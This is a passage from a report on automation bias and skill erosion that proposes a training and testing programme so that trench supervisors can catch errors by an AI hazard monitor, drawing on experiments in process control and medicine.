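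A single earlier false alarm is perhaps the most tempting of the weak reasons to disregard an alarm, because it feels like evidence. Since eleven in twelve alarms are false anyway, it barely changes the chance that the next one is true. It becomes useful only when someone has found what caused it and can confirm that the same thing has happened again.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

The best evidence on how to teach people when to disregard an AI output comes from laboratory experiments with automated aids that didn't learn from data. In two of them, people who had seen the aid fail did much better than people who had only heard that it could.

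Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. The researchers warned all the students that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for half the students and none for the other half. The researchers gave the first group feedback on which faults they had caught.

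In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to respond before the fault became extremely serious, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had presumably learned from the first miss, but on a worksite someone might be buried the first time an aid misses a hazard.

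The benefit didn't extend to a different kind of failure. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault at the end of the test, 74% of students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that showed the reverse. Trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing. A course that uses only false alarms may therefore do little for disagreement B, where the AI reports no danger and the supervisor has to find it unaided.

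Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students and a similar simulation. The aid eventually gave every student a wrong diagnosis. Of the students who had never seen the aid fail, 20.4% accepted it, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

Students' trust in the aid recovered from that single failure after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they still looked at about 97% of the relevant data when checking it, compared with 92% among students who had seen no failure. This effect was observed over only about two hours, so it can't show what a supervisor would do six months after a course.

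Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the data they needed to reject it, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Similarly, a supervisor could look straight at a crack in a flagged wall and not register it. Requiring supervisors to measure the crack by hand and write down the result should help, because that is harder to do without paying attention than ticking a box, though neither experiment tested this.

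These results conflict less than they appear to with a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Experience of failure reduced errors in both experiments but did not eliminate them, and the review is right that a warning or simple practice does little. The review also finds that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, so a trainee who only has to watch a wall will probably look more capable than the same person would with a phone ringing and a lorry to direct.

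Job experience only partly substitutes for training. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

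Everything often goes right in a supplier's demonstration, as it did with those first ten mammograms. An employer could have the supplier also show the system missing something on the first day, before supervisors decide how good it is.

### What courses on AI achieve

A course on how AI works is easier to organise than a staged failure, but one trial gives reason to doubt that a course is enough. Qazi, Ali and colleagues designed the randomised trial in *Trust or Verify?* (2025) to measure how far physicians follow a language model's mistakes. The 44 physicians who took part, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in what these models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

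*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment in which each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians whose recommendations had no inserted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with inserted errors, it averaged about 28 points per case.

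About 70% of participants consulted the model even though they didn't have to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Being free to ignore its output evidently didn't protect them much.

The trial can't show that the course was useless, because everyone had taken it and untrained physicians might have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom were also trained first. To measure what a course adds, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to take it and others to go without. An employer with several sites could do this by training a randomly chosen half of its supervisors a few months before the rest and testing both groups in between.

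A change to the display helped physicians who already had the training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of its recommendations again contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on assessments by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

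A trench display could similarly show a second estimate beside the first, such as a simple movement limit beside the learned risk score. But a traffic light is also an automated output, so a wrong green light would bring back the original problem.

Supervisors can also practise judging the trench before they look at the tablet, one of the remedies for over-reliance that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists. The paper also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This favours a screen that shows the sensor and its reading, which the supervisor can check with a tape measure, over a paragraph about why the model flagged a risk.

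Deciding before seeing the AI's output has a drawback. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who hadn't yet formed a view, but brought little benefit to those who had. Workers leave the trench when an alarm sounds, whatever the supervisor thinks, so the drawback affects the decision to reopen it. The supervisor should begin the inspection for reopening at the flagged wall, as though seeing it for the first time. A qualified deputy, if available, could do the inspection instead.

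### Losing the ability to notice

Even a supervisor who passes every test may get worse at spotting an AI system's errors after a year of working with a good one. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial process control, observed that, ironically, a more advanced control system may make the human operator's contribution more crucial. The supervisor matters most when the system is wrong, but a reliable system is rarely wrong, so supervisors get little practice at overruling it.

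*The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (2026), a trade article in Occupational Health & Safety, warns that once a camera reliably flags missing helmets, supervisors stop scanning for them and lose practice. The article distinguishes preventing accidents from recovering when something goes wrong anyway, which means noticing quickly, containing the consequences and learning from them. AI could improve prevention while weakening recovery, so injury figures might improve even as the crew becomes less able to deal with a fatal accident.

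The argument is plausible, and it fits what happened to the students whose aid had never failed. But the article contains no data, and the best-known field evidence, from medicine, is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2025 study of colonoscopies at several centres. Before the centres introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they did without the AI.

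Critics pointed out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent withdrawing the colonoscope, which is when they look for growths. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, would probably have fallen if the doctors had lost skill, but neither fell significantly.

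*Brainrot* (2026), which attributes the study to Budzyń and colleagues, mentions that colonoscopies were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. This allows a fair comparison between the two kinds of procedure, but it doesn't answer the critics, because the six-point fall is between two periods and patients weren't randomly assigned to a period.

Suppose, for illustration, that a trench supervisor's unaided detection rate fell by the same proportion, from 80% to about 63%. Missed dangers under the stop-wins rule would rise from 0.2 to about 0.37 per 1,000 shifts. If the system was out of service, leaving the supervisor as the only safeguard, they would rise from 2.0 to about 3.7 per 1,000 shifts.

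Shorter experiments, lasting minutes or hours, show related effects. In a fractions experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had AI help with the first 12 problems. While they had it, they solved more problems and gave up less often than people working alone. Once the researchers removed it, they solved fewer and gave up more often. Someone who gave up early while inspecting a long trench could miss a hazard.

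*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse after losing it, but people who found the puzzles hard may have asked for help more often. Participants in both experiments were doing a new task or a school exercise, so neither experiment shows that someone with twenty years of trench work would lose the ability to judge whether a trench wall is stable.

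The design of the system may matter too. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated aid they tested. People may therefore need more practice working without a tablet that does everything but the physical work than without one that only reports movement.

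*AI as Teammate* (2026), an article about medical training, argues that restoring the practice that AI displaced is, in principle, a simple remedy for a fading skill. It also considers the loss easy to detect, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. Detecting it this way requires an earlier assessment, so an employer that installs a trench monitor without first testing how well its supervisors find hazards will have nothing to compare later results with.

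### A programme for the trench

The programme below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. It starts from what each person has to do under the one-page rule.

| Role | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Pipelayers and other crew | Leave at once after an alarm or a stop, use the second way out, and call a stop themselves |
| Excavator driver | Lower the bucket away from people and keep the pump running |
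| Supervisor and deputies | Find danger behind a clear screen, test the sensors, inspect a flagged wall, tell good grounds from weak ones and record the decision |
| Soil engineer | Set the movement limits, maintain the list of failure patterns and decide on disputed walls |
| Control-room staff | Order a stop, report what the data show and leave the restart to the people at the trench |
| Managers and clients | Accept a stop without arguing and provide what the crew needs |

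People who use these systems ask for training in more than AI. For *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 nurses in Shanghai, whose needs included judging AI output critically and handling emergencies with the equipment. A course taught by a software supplier can easily leave out emergency handling.

Drills should cover what supervisors don't learn from ordinary work. Over 250 shifts a year, the supervisor in the example would get about 25 false alarms and two true ones, and the system would miss a danger about once every four years. The supervisor would therefore get plenty of practice in dismissing alarms and almost none in handling the situations that can kill somebody. More false alarms in the classroom could make this imbalance worse.

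Most drills should involve either a dangerous trench wall with no alarm or a true alarm at a wall that looks sound. In the first kind, trainees arrive at a practice trench with a loose brace or water at the foot of one wall, while the tablet shows no alarm. In the second, they have to measure the wall to find the movement. A smaller number of drills should include false alarms with a cause that trainees can find, such as a knocked post. Partway through some drills, the trainer should phone with a question or send a lorry to the gate.

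Trainers can keep planting errors on the real site, within strict limits. The employer must never suppress a real alarm, loosen real shoring or show a false all-clear to people inside the trench. A trainer can hang a small coloured tag on a wall to stand for a crack and note whether the supervisor reports it. Before anyone enters, the trainer can give the supervisor a training tablet with one frozen reading and see whether the sensor test catches it. Supervisors should know that these checks happen, but not when to expect them.

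Once a week, the supervisor could also cover the screen for the first hour of a shift but leave the siren on. This would keep the supervisor in practice at looking for hazards while the alarm still protected workers.

### A pass mark

Reichenbach and colleagues gave students a 45-minute test of the skills they had learned without the aid before letting them into the main experiment, where they would use it. An employer could follow the same order. A supervisor would first show that they can assess a trench wall without the tablet, then take a test of 50 staged walls with it before being authorized to reopen a trench.

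| Staged wall | Number | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with a true alarm | 15 | Reopens none |
| Dangerous, with a clear screen | 15 | Stops work at 11 or more |
| Safe, with a false alarm | 10 | Reopens 8 or more after inspection |
| Safe, with a clear screen | 10 | None, because an unnecessary stop doesn't count against anyone |

A supervisor who judges alarms without inspecting, and so overlooks 20% of true ones, has about a 3.5% chance of passing the first row, compared with 86% for one who inspects and overlooks 1%. In the second row, a supervisor who spots 80% of dangers passes 84% of the time, while one who has come to rely on the screen and spots 40% passes less than 1% of the time. Anyone who tries to pass by refusing to reopen anything fails the third row.

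Some good supervisors would also fail the test. Someone who inspects properly would pass all three rows only about seven times in ten, given those error rates and a 95% chance of reopening each safe wall, so the employer should allow a retake with different walls. Anyone who passes after missing four dangers behind a clear screen should review those four with the trainer before returning to site. An employer that needs more than 80% detection should raise the pass mark.

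Fifteen walls are too few to show that one person is safe, because even a perfect score in the first row is compatible with a true dismissal rate of up to 18%. Ten supervisors with perfect scores would provide 150 cases, enough to suggest that the group's average is below 2%, but one of them could still be much worse than the rest. Trainees will also look harder during a test in which 60% of walls are dangerous than on a site where 1% are. The unannounced tags help to show whether they stay as attentive on site.

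Morey and colleagues advise testing people and AI together, including when the AI's output is wrong, which supports this kind of test. But the particular marks and most of the timetable are matters of judgement.

| Part of the programme | When | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Test of hazard-spotting without the system | Before installation, then yearly | Judgement, prompted by the disputed colonoscopy result |
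| Drills with missed dangers and with wrong alarms | Before using the system on site | Experiments with students over a few hours |
| Judging the trench before unlocking the tablet | Every shift | Experiments, mostly in medicine, with mixed results |
| Staged-wall test | Before receiving authority to reopen | The experiments' general lesson. The marks are judgement |
| An hour with the screen covered | Weekly | Judgement, based on the argument about lost practice |
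| Short refresher drill | Every three months at first | Judgement |
| Full retest | After a software update, a long absence or a serious error | Judgement |

The three-month interval is a guess that the employer can adjust using its own supervisors' scores. If supervisors score as well at three months as they did on the day of the course, the employer can try a six-month interval with half of them. If their scores have dropped, particularly for clear screens, it should shorten the interval. The employer should use these results to decide who needs more practice, not to set bonuses, which would give supervisors a reason to find out in advance where the tags are.

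### Training managers to accept being overruled

The rule allows a pipelayer to stop a job that a director has promised to finish that day. Most managers would agree with this in a meeting. They may find it harder to accept on the phone, when a client is waiting and the AI system shows no hazard, so they need drills too.

In a simple version of the exercise, the supervisor calls the manager on a busy afternoon to report that the crew is out because something about the wall seems wrong, although the system shows no danger. The manager should ask whether everyone is safe and what the supervisor needs, then arrange other work for the crew. Asking how long it will take is reasonable. Reading the risk score back to the supervisor or asking whether they are sure puts pressure on them to restart, even if the manager doesn't intend it. A second person should listen in and tell the manager afterwards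 how the call sounded.

In some drills, the supervisor should stop work when the AI shows no hazard and then find nothing wrong. Nearly all real stops of this kind will end the same way, and how the manager reacts will affect whether the supervisor reports the next doubt. Managers also need to practise accepting stops caused by the system, for example when an alarm empties the trench for the third time in a week. They should have someone look for the cause rather than ask the supervisor to use common sense next time, which would teach the whole crew to dismiss alarms on weak grounds.

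Conventional safety courses may not provide enough practice. *Using AI as a Practice Partner in Safety Training* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) argues that they deliver knowledge well but often limit practice to one role-play with a colleague who barely understands the part. It suggests having an AI play the other person so that a supervisor can rehearse the call many times, in several languages if necessary, which could build fluency. But an AI playing the manager has no power over anyone's bonus, so at least some practice calls should be with the real manager.

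In the invented example, this training could matter more than preventing skill loss. If a manager's reactions led the supervisor to stay silent about half of their doubts, missed dangers would triple under the stop-wins rule. A loss of skill as large as the one in the colonoscopy study would less than double them.
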